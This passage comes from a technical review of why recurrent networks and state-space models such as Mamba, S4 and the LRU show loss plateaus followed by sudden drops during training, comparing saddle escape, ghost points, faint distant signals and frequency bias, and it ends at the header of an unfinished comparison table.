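The gradient for unit $k$ weights the error at time $t$ by $e^{-w_k t}$. Errors at large $t$ therefore barely affect the gradient for a unit that forgets quickly, even when those errors are large.

To turn this into a theorem, Li and colleagues split the target into two parts,

$$\rho(t)=\bar\rho(t)+\rho_0(t-M).$$

The first part, $\bar\rho$, is a sum of exponentials that the network can fit exactly. The second is a fixed shape, such as a Gaussian bump, that starts to matter only around time $M$. (They write $1/\omega$ for $M$.)

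Suppose the target is $e^{-t}+e^{-(t-M)^2/2}$, where the second term is a bump centered at $t=M$, and the network has already learned $e^{-t}$. The remaining loss is 1.77 wherever the bump lies, but the gradient shrinks as the bump moves later. For a unit with decay rate 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is about 0.0004 in magnitude at $M=10$ and 0.00000002 at $M=20$, which is 22,000 times smaller.

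Li and colleagues proved that if training starts near such a partial fit, with more units than $\bar\rho$ needs, the time until the loss changes by a small amount $\delta$ is at least of order

$$\frac{e^{cM}}{M^2}\,\min\left\{\frac{\delta}{\sqrt m},\ \ln(1+\delta)\right\},$$

where $c$ is the smallest starting decay rate. With $c=1$, moving the bump from $M=10$ to $M=20$ raises this bound about 5,500-fold. The theorem begins on the plateau, so it doesn't establish that training from random weights arrives there.

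The dependence on $c$ suggests a remedy. If the network in the example has a spare unit with a decay rate of 0.1 and an output weight of zero, the derivative with respect to that weight is about 0.68 at $M=20$, and the plateau disappears. This may be one reason Orvieto and colleagues obtained better accuracy when they initialized some LRU eigenvalues close to 1.

Li and colleagues found that networks with 16 hidden units quickly learned a sum of decaying exponentials, but their loss stalled for a long time on an Airy function, which oscillates before it decays. A tanh network trained with Adam also stalled on a simulated chaotic system driven by noise. Li and colleagues then varied $M$ in the exponential-plus-bump target and measured how long a diagonal network with ten units stayed on the plateau. The logarithm of this time was almost linear in $M$, as the theorem predicts.

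They also dropped the simplifying assumptions one at a time, using a full recurrent matrix, a tanh nonlinearity and the Adam optimiser, with sampled inputs instead of the exact loss. Plateaus occurred in every case and were somewhat milder with Adam. All these runs had the bump at $M=20$, so they support the claim that the plateau exists in more general networks but don't test whether it grows exponentially in them.

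Li and colleagues call this slowdown the curse of memory. They use the same name for a limit on representation. If the target fades as $t^{-(1+\omega)}$, they estimate that an error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $\omega\,\epsilon^{-1/\omega}$ units. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10 units at $\omega=1$ and 2,500 at $\omega=0.25$, up to a constant. A network with too few units would also stall, but further training would not end the stall.

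### Whether the flat region contains a saddle

In the bump example, the gradient is never zero at a point that fits $e^{-t}$ perfectly, because the bump is positive and always contributes a small gradient. But there are critical points very close by. Li and colleagues showed that these can be constructed by taking the best fit with fewer units, copying one of its units, and dividing that unit's output weight between the copies. The gradient stays zero however the weight is divided, so with two copies these points form a line.

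In the example, the best one-exponential fit near $e^{-t}$ differs from $e^{-t}$ by an amount that shrinks roughly as $e^{-M}$, so the line passes extremely close to the plateau. For large $M$, points on the line are saddles if both copies have positive output weights. The loss then falls slightly when one copy slows down and the other speeds up. If the output weights have opposite signs, the points are degenerate local minima, and small changes to the weights don't lower the loss to second order. Li and colleagues proved that the line divides into saddles and minima in the same way for targets made of two positive exponentials whose decay rates differ by a factor of less than about 3.7.

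Some of these plateaus lie near a saddle, so one could describe leaving them as saddle escape. But the curvature along the escape direction shrinks roughly as $e^{-M}$, which makes the plateau long even if the weights are of ordinary size. The lower bound also does not depend on whether the nearest critical point is a saddle. Proca and colleagues' escape rates for distant inputs contain a similar decaying factor, but in their analysis the weights also start near zero.

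Momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, should shorten the wait. Li and colleagues compared it with gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac12(x_1^2-\epsilon x_2^2)$, whose escape direction is very flat when $\epsilon$ is small. Escape takes time of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ under gradient flow and $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\sqrt\epsilon$ under idealised, frictionless momentum. For $\epsilon=0.0001$, their formulas predict that the loss takes about 23,000 units of training time to fall by 0.005 under gradient flow and about 300 under momentum.

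### Learning to wait with a ghost point

The nonlinear model in *A ghost mechanism* follows $\dot\kappa=r+\kappa^2$, the saddle-node example from earlier, and $r$ is its only trainable weight. It is trained to output 0 for a delay $T$ and then 1 until time $2T$. The state starts at zero, and the output switches to 1 when the state passes a very high threshold.

When $r$ is positive, the model has no fixed point. The state follows $\kappa(t)=\sqrt r\,\tan(\sqrt r\,t)$ and shoots off to infinity at time $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$. Setting this time equal to $T$ gives the optimum,

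$$r^*=\frac{\pi^2}{4T^2}.$$

For $T=100$, $r^*$ is about 0.00025. At this value, the state stays near zero and barely moves for most of the delay, as if a fixed point were there. Dynamicists call this slow region a ghost because it remains after the two fixed points of a saddle-node bifurcation have merged and disappeared.

The loss equals the length of time for which the output is wrong:

$$L(r)=\begin{cases}\left|\,T-\dfrac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right| & \text{if } r\ge r^*/4,\\[2mm] T & \text{if } r<r^*/4.\end{cases}$$

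Above $r^*$, the slope of this loss is $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$, which is small for large $r$ because the state escapes early whatever the exact value of $r$. The slope is 32 times steeper at $r^*$ than at $10r^*$. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, $r^{5/2}$ falls at a constant rate, so the number of steps from $r_0$ to the optimum is approximately

$$\frac{8}{5\pi\eta}\left(r_0^{5/2}-r^{*\,5/2}\right).$$

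For $T=100$, $r_0=10r^*$ and $\eta=10^{-10}$, this gives about 1,535 steps, and Dinc and colleagues observed the drop at about step 1,500. The loss starts at 68 and is still 55 after 83% of the steps and 25 after 99%. No bifurcation occurs, because $r$ remains positive.

The ghost doesn't cause the flat early part of this curve, because $r$ is still large during the plateau and the state leaves quickly. The bottleneck forms as the plateau ends, and the drop is steep because the escape time is sensitive to $r$ near $r^*$. The model also assumes that the network already has a place where its state moves slowest, so it can't be used to predict how long a randomly initialised network needs to develop one.

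The same steepness limits the learning rate. At $r^*$, the slope changes abruptly from $-2T^3/\pi^2$ to $2T^3/\pi^2$, and gradient descent jumps back and forth across the minimum. If a single step from there can reach $r^*/4$, the model ends up where its output stays at 0 for the entire trial, the loss is $T$ and the gradient is exactly zero. The critical learning rate is

$$\eta^*=\frac{3\pi^4}{32}\,T^{-5},$$

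or $T^{-4}$ scaling if the loss is averaged over time. At $T=100$, the formula gives $9\times10^{-10}$, and learning failed in simulations at and above this rate. The resulting plateau lies at a higher loss than the one before the drop. It needs no bifurcation either, since values of $r$ between 0 and $r^*/4$ have a zero gradient but no fixed point.

Dinc and colleagues tested these ideas on tanh networks of 100 neurons whose recurrent matrix had rank one. One variable describes the behaviour of such a network, so they could plot its dynamics at every stage of training. With a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed, but the network still had only one fixed point within the range they searched. With a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred and the gradient almost vanished. The loss then plateaued and never recovered.

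They then trained 100 of these networks at a high learning rate for 6,000 passes through the data. At some point, 74 learned the task, but 48 ended in the no-learning zone, so at least 22 learned it and then lost it. Making the output switch less sharply between 0 and 1 allowed the stuck networks to learn again. This changed how the output depends on the state but not the recurrent weights, so a saturated output was part of what kept the gradient near zero.

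Ghosts and bifurcations can also occur in the same training run. A rank-two network learned to report one of two cues after a delay, and its loss dropped sharply twice. At the first drop, the network gained two attractors, one for each cue, but it responded too early. At the second, it formed two ghosts that delayed the response. Counting fixed points would have explained only the first drop. A numerical search could also misclassify a slow ghost as a fixed point, falsely indicating a bifurcation.

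Full-rank networks trained on the delay task tolerated learning rates almost a hundred times higher than rank-one networks did, but they also sometimes got stuck. Dinc and colleagues warn that momentum and adaptive optimisers can make the problem worse by building up speed or enlarging steps on the flat part of the loss, just before it becomes steep.

A contracting linear recurrence can't form a ghost by itself. Under constant input, its state converges to its only fixed point, whereas a ghost requires the state to slow down and then speed up again.

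### A mode with the wrong frequency

Many state-space layers have complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary parts set the frequencies at which their modes oscillate. In *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) asked whether training can move a mode to a frequency it doesn't already cover.

Consider a mode in continuous time with eigenvalue $x+iy$, where $x$ is negative, and output weight $\xi+i\zeta$. Let $G(s)$ describe how the layer responds to an input of frequency $s$. Changing $y$ alters this response mostly near $s=y$. The gradient for $y$ is

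$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\partial L}{\partial G(s)}\,K(s)\,ds,\qquad K(s)=\frac{\zeta\left((s-y)^2-x^2\right)-2\xi x(s-y)}{\left(x^2+(s-y)^2\right)^2}.$$

Far from the mode's frequency, $K$ falls as the inverse square of the distance. If $\zeta=0$, only the second term remains, and $K$ falls as the inverse cube. Moving an error from a distance of 10 to 100 reduces its influence a hundredfold, or a thousandfold if $\zeta=0$.

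Yu and colleagues illustrated the cube law with one trainable mode, holding $\zeta$ at 0. Their target had a large peak at frequency −50, a peak 25 times smaller at 50, and a ripple around zero. The influence of the two peaks should balance at a starting frequency of about 24.5, where the small peak's proximity makes up for its size. Modes did move toward the small peak if they started above this value and toward the large one if they started below it, except that modes that entered the ripple got stuck there, although its amplitude was only 0.2% of the large peak's.

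These stuck modes were in local minima, so they would not have produced a later drop in the loss. A plateau that does end occurs in the simplest task of Zucchet and Orvieto, in which a one-unit student network $h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+x_t$ imitates a teacher of the same form with eigenvalue 0.99. If the student's eigenvalue has the right magnitude, 0.99, but is rotated by an angle $\theta$, the loss for white-noise inputs is 24.8 at $\theta=0.02$, 47.8 at 0.1 and 49.7 at 1. Beyond the narrow well around $\theta=0$, the slope of the loss is about $2(1-0.99^2)/\theta^3$, another cube law.

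If only the angle is trainable, gradient flow makes $\theta^4$ fall at a roughly constant rate. The loss stays almost flat until the angle nears the target, then drops steeply. The well around the target has a half-width of about 0.21 for an eigenvalue of size 0.9 and only 0.02 for one of size 0.99, so a longer memory requires more precise tuning. In a full network, the eigenvalue's size and the output weights would also change, and the mode might shrink before it reached the right frequency.

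In a larger model, training changed the decay rates far more than the frequencies. Yu and colleagues trained S4D, a diagonal version of S4, to classify small images that it read as sequences of pixels. After 100 passes through the data, the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues, which set the frequencies, had changed by 1.43% on average. The real parts, which set the decay rates, had changed by about a thousand times their starting values, and the products of the read-in and readout weights had changed by 118%. This fits the theory, but the frequencies would also change little if they were already useful at the start.

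Their two interventions strengthen the case. One spreads the initial frequencies over a wider range, and the other multiplies the layer's response by $(1+|s|)^\beta$, so that the influence of distant errors on $y$ falls as $|s|^{\beta-2}$ instead of $|s|^{-2}$. In the two-peak example, $\beta=2$ brought every mode to one of the peaks. In an image-denoising model with default settings, low-frequency noise passed through about 18,000 times more readily than high-frequency noise. With initial frequencies ten times higher and $\beta=1$, the ratio was about 6. Yu and colleagues did not measure plateau length in these experiments, so frequency bias remains only a possible cause of loss drops in trained SSMs.

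### Steep directions that force small steps

A network can also train slowly because part of its loss surface is too steep. The state's sensitivity to its recurrent eigenvalue, described earlier, rises sharply as the eigenvalue nears 1, even though backpropagated errors still shrink at every step. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the "curse of memory", a name they borrow from Li and colleagues, who use it for a gradient that is too small.

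High sensitivity limits the learning rate, which makes every flat stretch take more steps, but it doesn't flatten the loss by itself. An example is the one-number student with a real eigenvalue that starts at zero and is the only trainable weight. Near the solution, plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the mean squared sensitivity. This limit is 0.0076 for a teacher eigenvalue of 0.9 and 0.000008 for 0.99. At these learning rates, the student's eigenvalue takes about 54 steps to reach 0.5 in the first case and 43,000 in the second. At that point in the second case, 97% of the initial loss remains.

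Under gradient flow, the two students would take similar times to reach 0.5, about 0.41 and 0.34 units. The gradient starts with a magnitude close to 1, so there is no saddle, and the eigenvalue stays inside the stability boundary. The loss is flat early because most of the improvement comes near the end of the path, as in Bordelon and colleagues' integrator with fixed read-in and readout.

Zucchet and Orvieto also compared dense and diagonal recurrences on a harder version of the task. The teachers were random linear networks with 10 hidden units, whose eigenvalues they moved to a chosen distance from the stability boundary. The students, a dense linear network and an LRU, each had 64 hidden units and trained for 10,000 steps with Adam on sequences of 300 inputs. As the teacher's memory lengthened, the dense network came to perform far worse than the LRU, although it had ten times as many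 parameters.

To find the reason, they changed the dense network into an LRU in stages. Most of the gap closed at the first stage, when they restricted the recurrent matrix to blocks of two units and doubled the number of units. Switching to complex numbers, normalising the inputs and using the exponential parametrisation helped less. The smaller networks were slightly less expressive than the dense one, so the improvement must have come from easier optimisation.

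The second derivatives of the loss at the solution help explain the result. In networks with four hidden units, Zucchet and Orvieto found almost the same range of curvatures for the dense and the diagonal recurrence. But the directions of highest curvature each involved only a few weights in the diagonal network and many in the dense one. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, so in a diagonal network it can take small steps for the few sensitive weights and larger steps for the rest. In a dense network it has to take small steps for almost all of them. This advantage weakens when a network has many units with similar eigenvalues.

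The LRU's method for reducing sensitivity to an eigenvalue's magnitude doesn't work for its angle. Making the angle's parametrisation depend on the magnitude would fix this, but Zucchet and Orvieto found that it hurts learning far from the solution. In four-block language networks at initialisation, the gradients of an LRU with long memory stayed under control, except for those of the angles. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest that the difficulty with angles may explain why several recent SSMs use only real eigenvalues.

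The teacher-student comparison measured how well the students matched the teacher at the end of training. It supports the claim that dense networks with long memory are hard to optimise, but it doesn't establish that their loss has a plateau followed by a drop.

### Predictions for the length of a plateau

Changing the learning rate alone does little to distinguish these mechanisms. Far below the stability limit, halving it doubles the number of steps under all of them, because training follows the same path more slowly. Changing the scale of the initial weights is more informative. Near a strict saddle, the plateau lengthens logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, while the other mechanisms can produce plateaus with weights of ordinary size.

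In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the starting weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\lambda$ the size of the target eigenvalue. "Derived" marks a prediction that follows from the equations but that the experiments above did not test.

| Cause of the plateau | Smaller starting weights | Longer memory | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a strict saddle | Wait grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ (derived for recurrent networks) | Exponentially longer if only distant inputs matter, almost unchanged for a leaky integrator (derived) | Steps grow as $1/\eta$ (derived) |
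| Error too far back in the sequence | No effect once the network has fitted the short memory (derived) | Grows at least as $e^{cM}/M^2$, and simulations of diagonal networks agree | Steps grow as $1/\eta$ (derived) |
| Approach to a ghost point | Depends on the starting value $r_0$, with steps growing as $r_0^{5/2}$, which fits one run | Steps at the critical learning rate grow as $T^5$ for a fixed $r_0$ (derived) | Steps grow as $1/\eta$ (derived), and learning fails above $\eta^*$, as simulations at $T=100$ confirm |
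| Mode at the wrong frequency, with only its angle trainable | No effect, but time grows as the fourth power of the starting distance (derived) | Time grows as $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ (derived) | Steps grow as $1/\eta$ unless the mode is in a local minimum (derived) |
| Small steps forced by a sensitive eigenvalue | Not required, since the plateau occurs with read-in and readout fixed at 1 (derived) | Steps at the highest stable learning rate grow as $(1-\lambda^2)^{-3}$ (derived) | Steps grow as $1/\eta$ (derived) |

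## Which account fits loss jumps in state-space models

Saddle escape explains loss jumps in SSMs better than bifurcation does, though the case for it is largely an argument by elimination. Stable SSM layers can't gain attractors during ordinary training, yet their loss still jumps. In the theory of linear recurrent networks, such jumps occur near saddles without any change in the attractors.

The contraction argument supports the claim about attractors, except for S4 layers with unconstrained eigenvalues, layers whose decay factors can come arbitrarily close to 1, and models that receive their own outputs as inputs. The conclusion that saddles explain the plateaus is less secure, because even with bifurcations ruled out, a faint signal from distant inputs or a very sensitive decay rate can also make the loss flat. That conclusion also needs evidence that SSMs have suitable saddles and that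 training stays near them for a long time.

### An SSM with a fixed recurrence

Smékal and colleagues solved the training of a one-layer linear SSM by describing it in terms of frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of length $L$ as a sum of $L$ oscillations. A stable linear layer multiplies the input's $k$-th oscillation, $X_k$, by a single complex number $H_k$. If the state is one number,

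$$H_k=CB\,G_k,\qquad G_k=\frac{1}{1-A\,e^{-2\pi i k/L}}.$$

The squared error summed over frequencies is $L$ times the squared error summed over time steps. Gradient flow therefore takes the same path on either loss and differs only in speed.

With $A$ fixed, only two properties of the data affect training:

$$\sigma=\sum_k Y_k X_k^* G_k^*,\qquad \eta=\sum_k |X_k|^2|G_k|^2,$$

where $Y_k$ is the target's $k$-th oscillation. The first measures how well the layer's state matches the target, and the second measures the size of the state. If the read-in and readout start equal, their product $\Lambda=CB$ follows

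$$\tau\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\Lambda(\sigma-\eta\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda(t)=\frac{\sigma/\eta}{1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{\eta\Lambda_0}-1\right)e^{-2\sigma t/\tau}}.$$

This is the S-shaped curve of a two-layer network. It starts near a saddle at $B=C=0$, whatever $A$ is. Here, $\sigma$ and $\eta$ have the same roles as $g(b)$ and $R(b)$ in Proca and colleagues' equations.

A fixed recurrence limits how far the loss can fall. Suppose the target comes from a one-dimensional recurrence with eigenvalue 0.99, the inputs are white noise, and the layer's eigenvalue is fixed at 0.9. The best $\Lambda$ then removes only 32% of the initial loss. Training has to change $A$ to remove the rest.

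Smékal and colleagues solved the training of $A$ only on its own, with $B$ and $C$ fixed and inputs of a single frequency. For a constant input, a one-number state and $B=1$, the equation is

$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{C}{(1-A)^2}\left(\sigma-\frac{C\eta}{1-A}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\eta$ no longer include the factor $G_k$. If $A$ starts at 0 and its target is 0.99, it takes about 87% of the training time to reach 0.5, and 98% of the loss remains at that point. As with Bordelon and colleagues' integrator when only its decay rate was trainable, no saddle causes this slow beginning.

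The S-shaped curve also gives only one drop in the loss. Smékal and colleagues conclude that the strongest covariances between input and output are learned first, but in the one-number model, $\sigma$ sums over all the frequencies and only one product grows, so their result compares how fast different tasks are learned. Several drops within one run would require several products that grow at different times.

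They report that learning is about $N$ times faster for a state with $N$ identical components. This speed-up follows if one shared number sets all $N$ read-in weights and another sets all $N$ readout weights, because each shared number receives the sum of $N$ gradients. If gradient flow changes the weights separately, the total strength $N\,CB$ follows the same equation for every $N$. A larger state then learns faster only because its total strength starts $N$ times larger, which shortens the wait by $\tau\ln(N)/2\sigma$.

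Smékal and colleagues also wrote down, but did not solve, the equations for a stack of linear layers, in which each layer's gradient contains the responses of all the other layers as factors. With two layers and tiny weights, four small numbers multiply, so the saddle at the origin is degenerate and escaping it could take very long. But practical SSMs usually add each block's input to its output. This skip connection lets the signal bypass a layer with small weights, so small weights in one layer needn't shrink the gradients of the others.

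### Saddles in the recurrence itself

A saddle can also arise in $A$ when the read-in and readout are of ordinary size. The polynomial equation introduced earlier for each entry of a diagonal $A$ still holds if a nonlinear network processes the SSM's output.

The simplest case in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* has one training sequence of seven steps, a 1 followed by six zeros, with a target output of 1. All read-in and readout weights are fixed at 1. The output is the sum of the sixth powers of the entries, so at first each entry follows

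$$\frac{da_j}{dt}\approx 12\,a_j^5 .$$

An entry that starts at 0.10 starts growing rapidly after about 208 units of training time. By then, an entry that started at 0.09 has only reached 0.12, and it stops growing when the first entry removes the error. The origin is a degenerate saddle, and halving an entry's starting value makes the wait before rapid growth 16 times longer.

Experiments with ten-dimensional students and a one-dimensional teacher showed the same selective growth, both for an SSM alone and for one followed by a nonlinear network. As the theory predicts, this growth disappeared when some sequences had large final elements. Training an SSM inside a nonlinear network can therefore produce the kind of growth that saddle theory describes. However, the results depend on initializing the entries of $A$ near zero, and the paper notes that modern SSMs are initialized differently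 to avoid vanishing gradients.

### Loss jumps in trained models

Most of the measured loss jumps in SSMs come from Mamba, so the evidence for such jumps is mostly about one family of models. Studies of S4, the LRU and S5 (a layer related to S4 that handles many inputs and outputs together) usually report final accuracy, not how the loss changed during training.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, plotted the loss of one-layer models on associative recall, a task in which the model reads pairs of keys and values, then gives the values for several of the keys. In the plotted runs, each sequence had 256 tokens, including 16 pairs. Mamba solved the task with a width of 64, and they report a significant sudden change in its loss. However, the plot's caption calls Mamba's learning smooth, so this is not a clear example of loss plateaus separated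 by sudden drops.

Hyena, a comparison model that replaces the recurrence with long convolutions, learned gradually and reached full accuracy at a width of 1,024, so the task can be learned without a sudden drop in loss. One-layer attention with a width of 2,048 had a sudden loss drop but didn't become more accurate. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that training was moving it toward an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats what followed it. The plotted curves show loss and accuracy, which aren't enough to determine whether Mamba was near a saddle before its loss dropped.

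Across more than 3,000 runs, Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates. A saddle could explain why low rates fail, because training may run out of steps before it leaves the plateau. It doesn't explain why slightly higher rates also fail. A more likely cause there is the steep directions in the loss that a long memory creates. DeltaNet, whose updates preserve most directions of the state, worked over almost as wide a range of rates as a Transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the difference to Mamba's decay factors, which make gradients vanish over long distances.

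The jump may not involve the recurrence. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few earlier ones. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found that Mamba performs the induction step of associative recall through this convolution, not its state-space layer. Yet Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba reached 98% accuracy without the convolution, so Mamba can learn more than one solution.

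In state tracking, the sharpest change comes from a four-layer Mamba trained on parity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measured this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict the answer from the hidden activity. Probe accuracy on Mamba's last layer rose from below 60% to above 99% in about 1,500 training steps, while accuracy on a Transformer's layers improved over many thousands. The pattern reversed on Dyck, a nested-bracket task, where probes could predict the answer from the Transformer's layers almost immediately. The curves come from one random seed, and probe accuracy can jump even when the loss changes smoothly.

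A jump on parity also doesn't prove that the model has learned to track parity. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) reports that a two-layer Mamba reached 100% accuracy on its training data but about 50%, no better than guessing, on longer sequences, while an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached 100% on both. The paper also proves that a model combining Mamba and S4D layers can't solve parity at every length with finite precision. A sudden improvement in such a model must therefore come from a solution that works only up to some length, and that solution doesn't require two stable states for odd and even.

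The weakest evidence is an analysis of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns to generalise. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that Mamba's performance jumped by 0.18 at epoch 132. They suggest that the jump was triggered by the emergence of three internal features at epochs 125, 128 and 130. But they count 58 transition points during training, so some would come shortly before the largest jump by chance. They report no repeat runs, and no eigenvalues or curvature for the transition.

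### A plateau without a zero gradient

*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a plateau in a Mamba-like model. Its task uses $P$ fixed items, each with a usual label of 1 or −1. The model reads a list of labelled items, then has to repeat the label that one of them had in the list. In each list, every label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$. The model can memorise the usual labels and be right with probability $1-\epsilon$, or retrieve the label from the list and always be right.

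Their simplified model is linear attention with a decay factor, and two numbers describe its behaviour on a given item. The memorised label has strength $u$, and the readout of the label in the list has strength $v$. By the time the model answers, the item's contribution to the state has faded to a fraction $\alpha$. The score for the correct answer is

$$(1+\alpha)u+\alpha v\quad\text{or}\quad-(1+\alpha)u+\alpha v,$$

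depending on whether the label in the list is the usual one or the flipped one. Both strengths start at zero, and the ratio of their contributions' initial growth rates, retrieval to memorisation, is

$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

For 100 items and $\epsilon=0.1$, retrieval grows 14 times faster than memorisation if $\alpha=0.5$, but 82 times slower if $\alpha=0.01$.

With strong decay, the loss therefore falls in two stages. In this example it starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Memorisation brings it to 0.33, the lowest loss possible without retrieval, and it stays there until $v$ and $\alpha$ have grown enough for retrieval to take over. Tong and colleagues derived that this takes a time of order

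$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0\ln(1/\alpha_0)},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the initial value of $\alpha$. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 6.7 times longer. Because $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with distance, a relevant item farther back can lengthen the plateau enormously. If the state keeps 90% of its content at each step, moving the item from 40 to 80 steps back makes the plateau about 34 times longer.

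This plateau isn't a saddle in the strict sense, because its gradient is small but not zero. When the model has memorised the labels perfectly, $v$ still grows at the rate $2\alpha\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, which is 0.0018 for $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. But the equations also imply a direction of negative curvature, because increasing $v$ and weakening the decay each make the other more useful, as is typical near a saddle. Negative curvature on a plateau therefore doesn't establish that training is near a saddle.

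Simulations of the simplified model matched the predicted escape times. Tong and colleagues then trained larger models to retrieve eight-token values from lists of up to 512 pairs. They changed each value token with probability 0.1, so memorisation alone gave about 43% accuracy. Models with the strongest initial decay stayed at this level for the whole run, and those with weaker decay left it sooner. On a task of choosing logical rules by name, models with very weak initial decay never fully memorised the names.

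Tong and colleagues found that escape time in the larger models increased with the initial decay rate, as their formula predicts, but only roughly in proportion to the factor by which they scaled that rate. The formula predicts a much faster increase, because $\alpha$ falls exponentially with the decay rate at a fixed distance. They had derived it for one item at one position, whereas the larger models retrieved many items at many distances.

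These experiments changed the length of the plateau by changing the initial decay, which rules out the number of attractors as the cause if the layers remain contracting. They don't rule out a saddle, because in the equations of Proca and colleagues, stronger decay also slows the escape from a saddle when distant inputs matter. Separating the two mechanisms would require varying the initial size of the other weights while keeping the decay constant.

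### What the theory of Mamba training proves

Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, prove that gradient descent can train a simplified Mamba block to generalise. The block has one layer with an input-dependent gate, followed by a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. It learns to classify sequences whose tokens are noisy copies of perpendicular patterns, some of which affect the label.

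In one version of the task, the label depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. The sufficient number of training steps grows as the inverse square of the difference between the two patterns' shares of the tokens. This inverse square is 100 for shares of 30% and 20%, and about 11 for shares of 40% and 10%. During training, the gate learns to admit the relevant pattern more strongly, while irrelevant patterns have little effect on the gate.

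In another version, the label depends on whether two copies of a pattern are close together or far apart. If their distance is $d_1$ in one class and $d_2$ in the other, with $d_1<d_2$, the sufficient number of steps grows as

$$\frac{1}{2^{-d_1}-2^{-d_2}}.$$

The base of 2 comes from the untrained gate, which carries half of the state forward at each step. Increasing the distances from 5 and 10 to 10 and 20 makes the bound about 31 times larger. This resembles the waiting times of Tong and colleagues, but it is an upper bound on training time, so a model could learn much sooner, or its loss could fall steadily throughout. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove that training succeeds and describe what the gate learns, but they don't derive a plateau, a saddle or a sequence of drops.

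### Realistic starting weights, optimisers and layers

Practical SSMs often start with eigenvalues near 1, far from the zero recurrence in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, which is a good reason not to expect their decay rates to emerge one at a time from zero. This objection to saddle escape doesn't apply to the saddle that Smékal and colleagues found at $B=C=0$, which exists for any $A$. How close training starts to that saddle depends on the initial size of the read-in $B$ and readout $C$, and at ordinary sizes it starts away from the saddle.

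Mamba could also have saddles that depend on other weights. It computes $B$ and $C$ from the tokens using trained matrices, so the influence of an earlier token on a later output contains a product of these matrices. When both are small, each one's gradient is small too, as in a two-layer network. Tong and colleagues fixed the corresponding matrices in their simplified model to the identity, which removes this product. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether a full Mamba model also has to escape such a saddle.

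*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) greatly improved copying and recall by initializing state-space layers to imitate linear attention. This result is compatible with both mechanisms, because these starting weights could preserve distant information, move training away from a saddle, or both.

Adaptive optimisers are a more serious problem for the quantitative theory. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a tiny gradient that keeps the same sign still changes the weight by about the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight near zero would reach 0.1 in about 100 steps. The logarithmic waiting times of gradient flow therefore don't apply under Adam, and a long plateau needs a further explanation. Sampling noise may be one, since it can keep reversing the sign of a small gradient. Okpekpe and Orvieto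 observed their jumps under Adam, so the gradient-flow formulas can't be used directly to predict when those jumps occur.

Zhang and colleagues' theory of saddle-to-saddle learning covers several nonlinear architectures, though not recurrent ones. The selective growth of recurrent entries also still occurred when a nonlinear network followed the SSM. But normalisation layers in a practical SSM can scale a small signal back up to ordinary size. The reply to the objection shows that saddles are possible in realistic SSMs, but leaves open whether training starts near one or passes near one later.

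### Linear attention and transformers

Linear attention is the model of Tong and colleagues without decay, which makes it the closest architecture with a solved stepwise loss curve. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, trained one linear attention layer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Each mode's strength is a product of two weights and follows an S-shaped curve during training. Its speed is proportional to the square of the input variance along the mode's direction, so a mode with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn. The measured loss matched the predicted plateaus and drops.

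This is mode-by-mode learning in a model that combines tokens much as Mamba does. It also assumes that the examples and the rules share directions, so the modes don't interfere. Adding decay would make the signal depend on distance as well as direction, and no comparable solution exists for a selective SSM.

Transformers without recurrence also have plateaus. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with linear attention to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, keeping the remainder after division by 17. During the plateau, the model had learned the first output, a copy of the first number, but tended to repeat itself on the rest. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose noticeably.

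Gopalani and Hu then sped up learning by multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by 10 from the start, and slowed it by multiplying that attention by 0.2 or 0.5. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings at their final values and retrained the other layers, the plateau nearly disappeared. Starting with the final values of only the feedforward layer or only the embeddings didn't help. These experiments located the bottleneck in the attention layer but didn't establish whether a saddle slowed that layer's learning. The same kind of experiment could locate the bottleneck in an SSM.

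### Tests that would separate the explanations

No published study has followed an SSM through a loss jump while measuring its eigenvalues, contraction, gradient and curvature together. The table lists the results each explanation predicts. "Faint distant signal" refers to plateaus like the one Tong and colleagues describe, and "input and output weights" includes the matrices that compute Mamba's $B$ and $C$.

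| Test | Saddle escape | Bifurcation | Faint distant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
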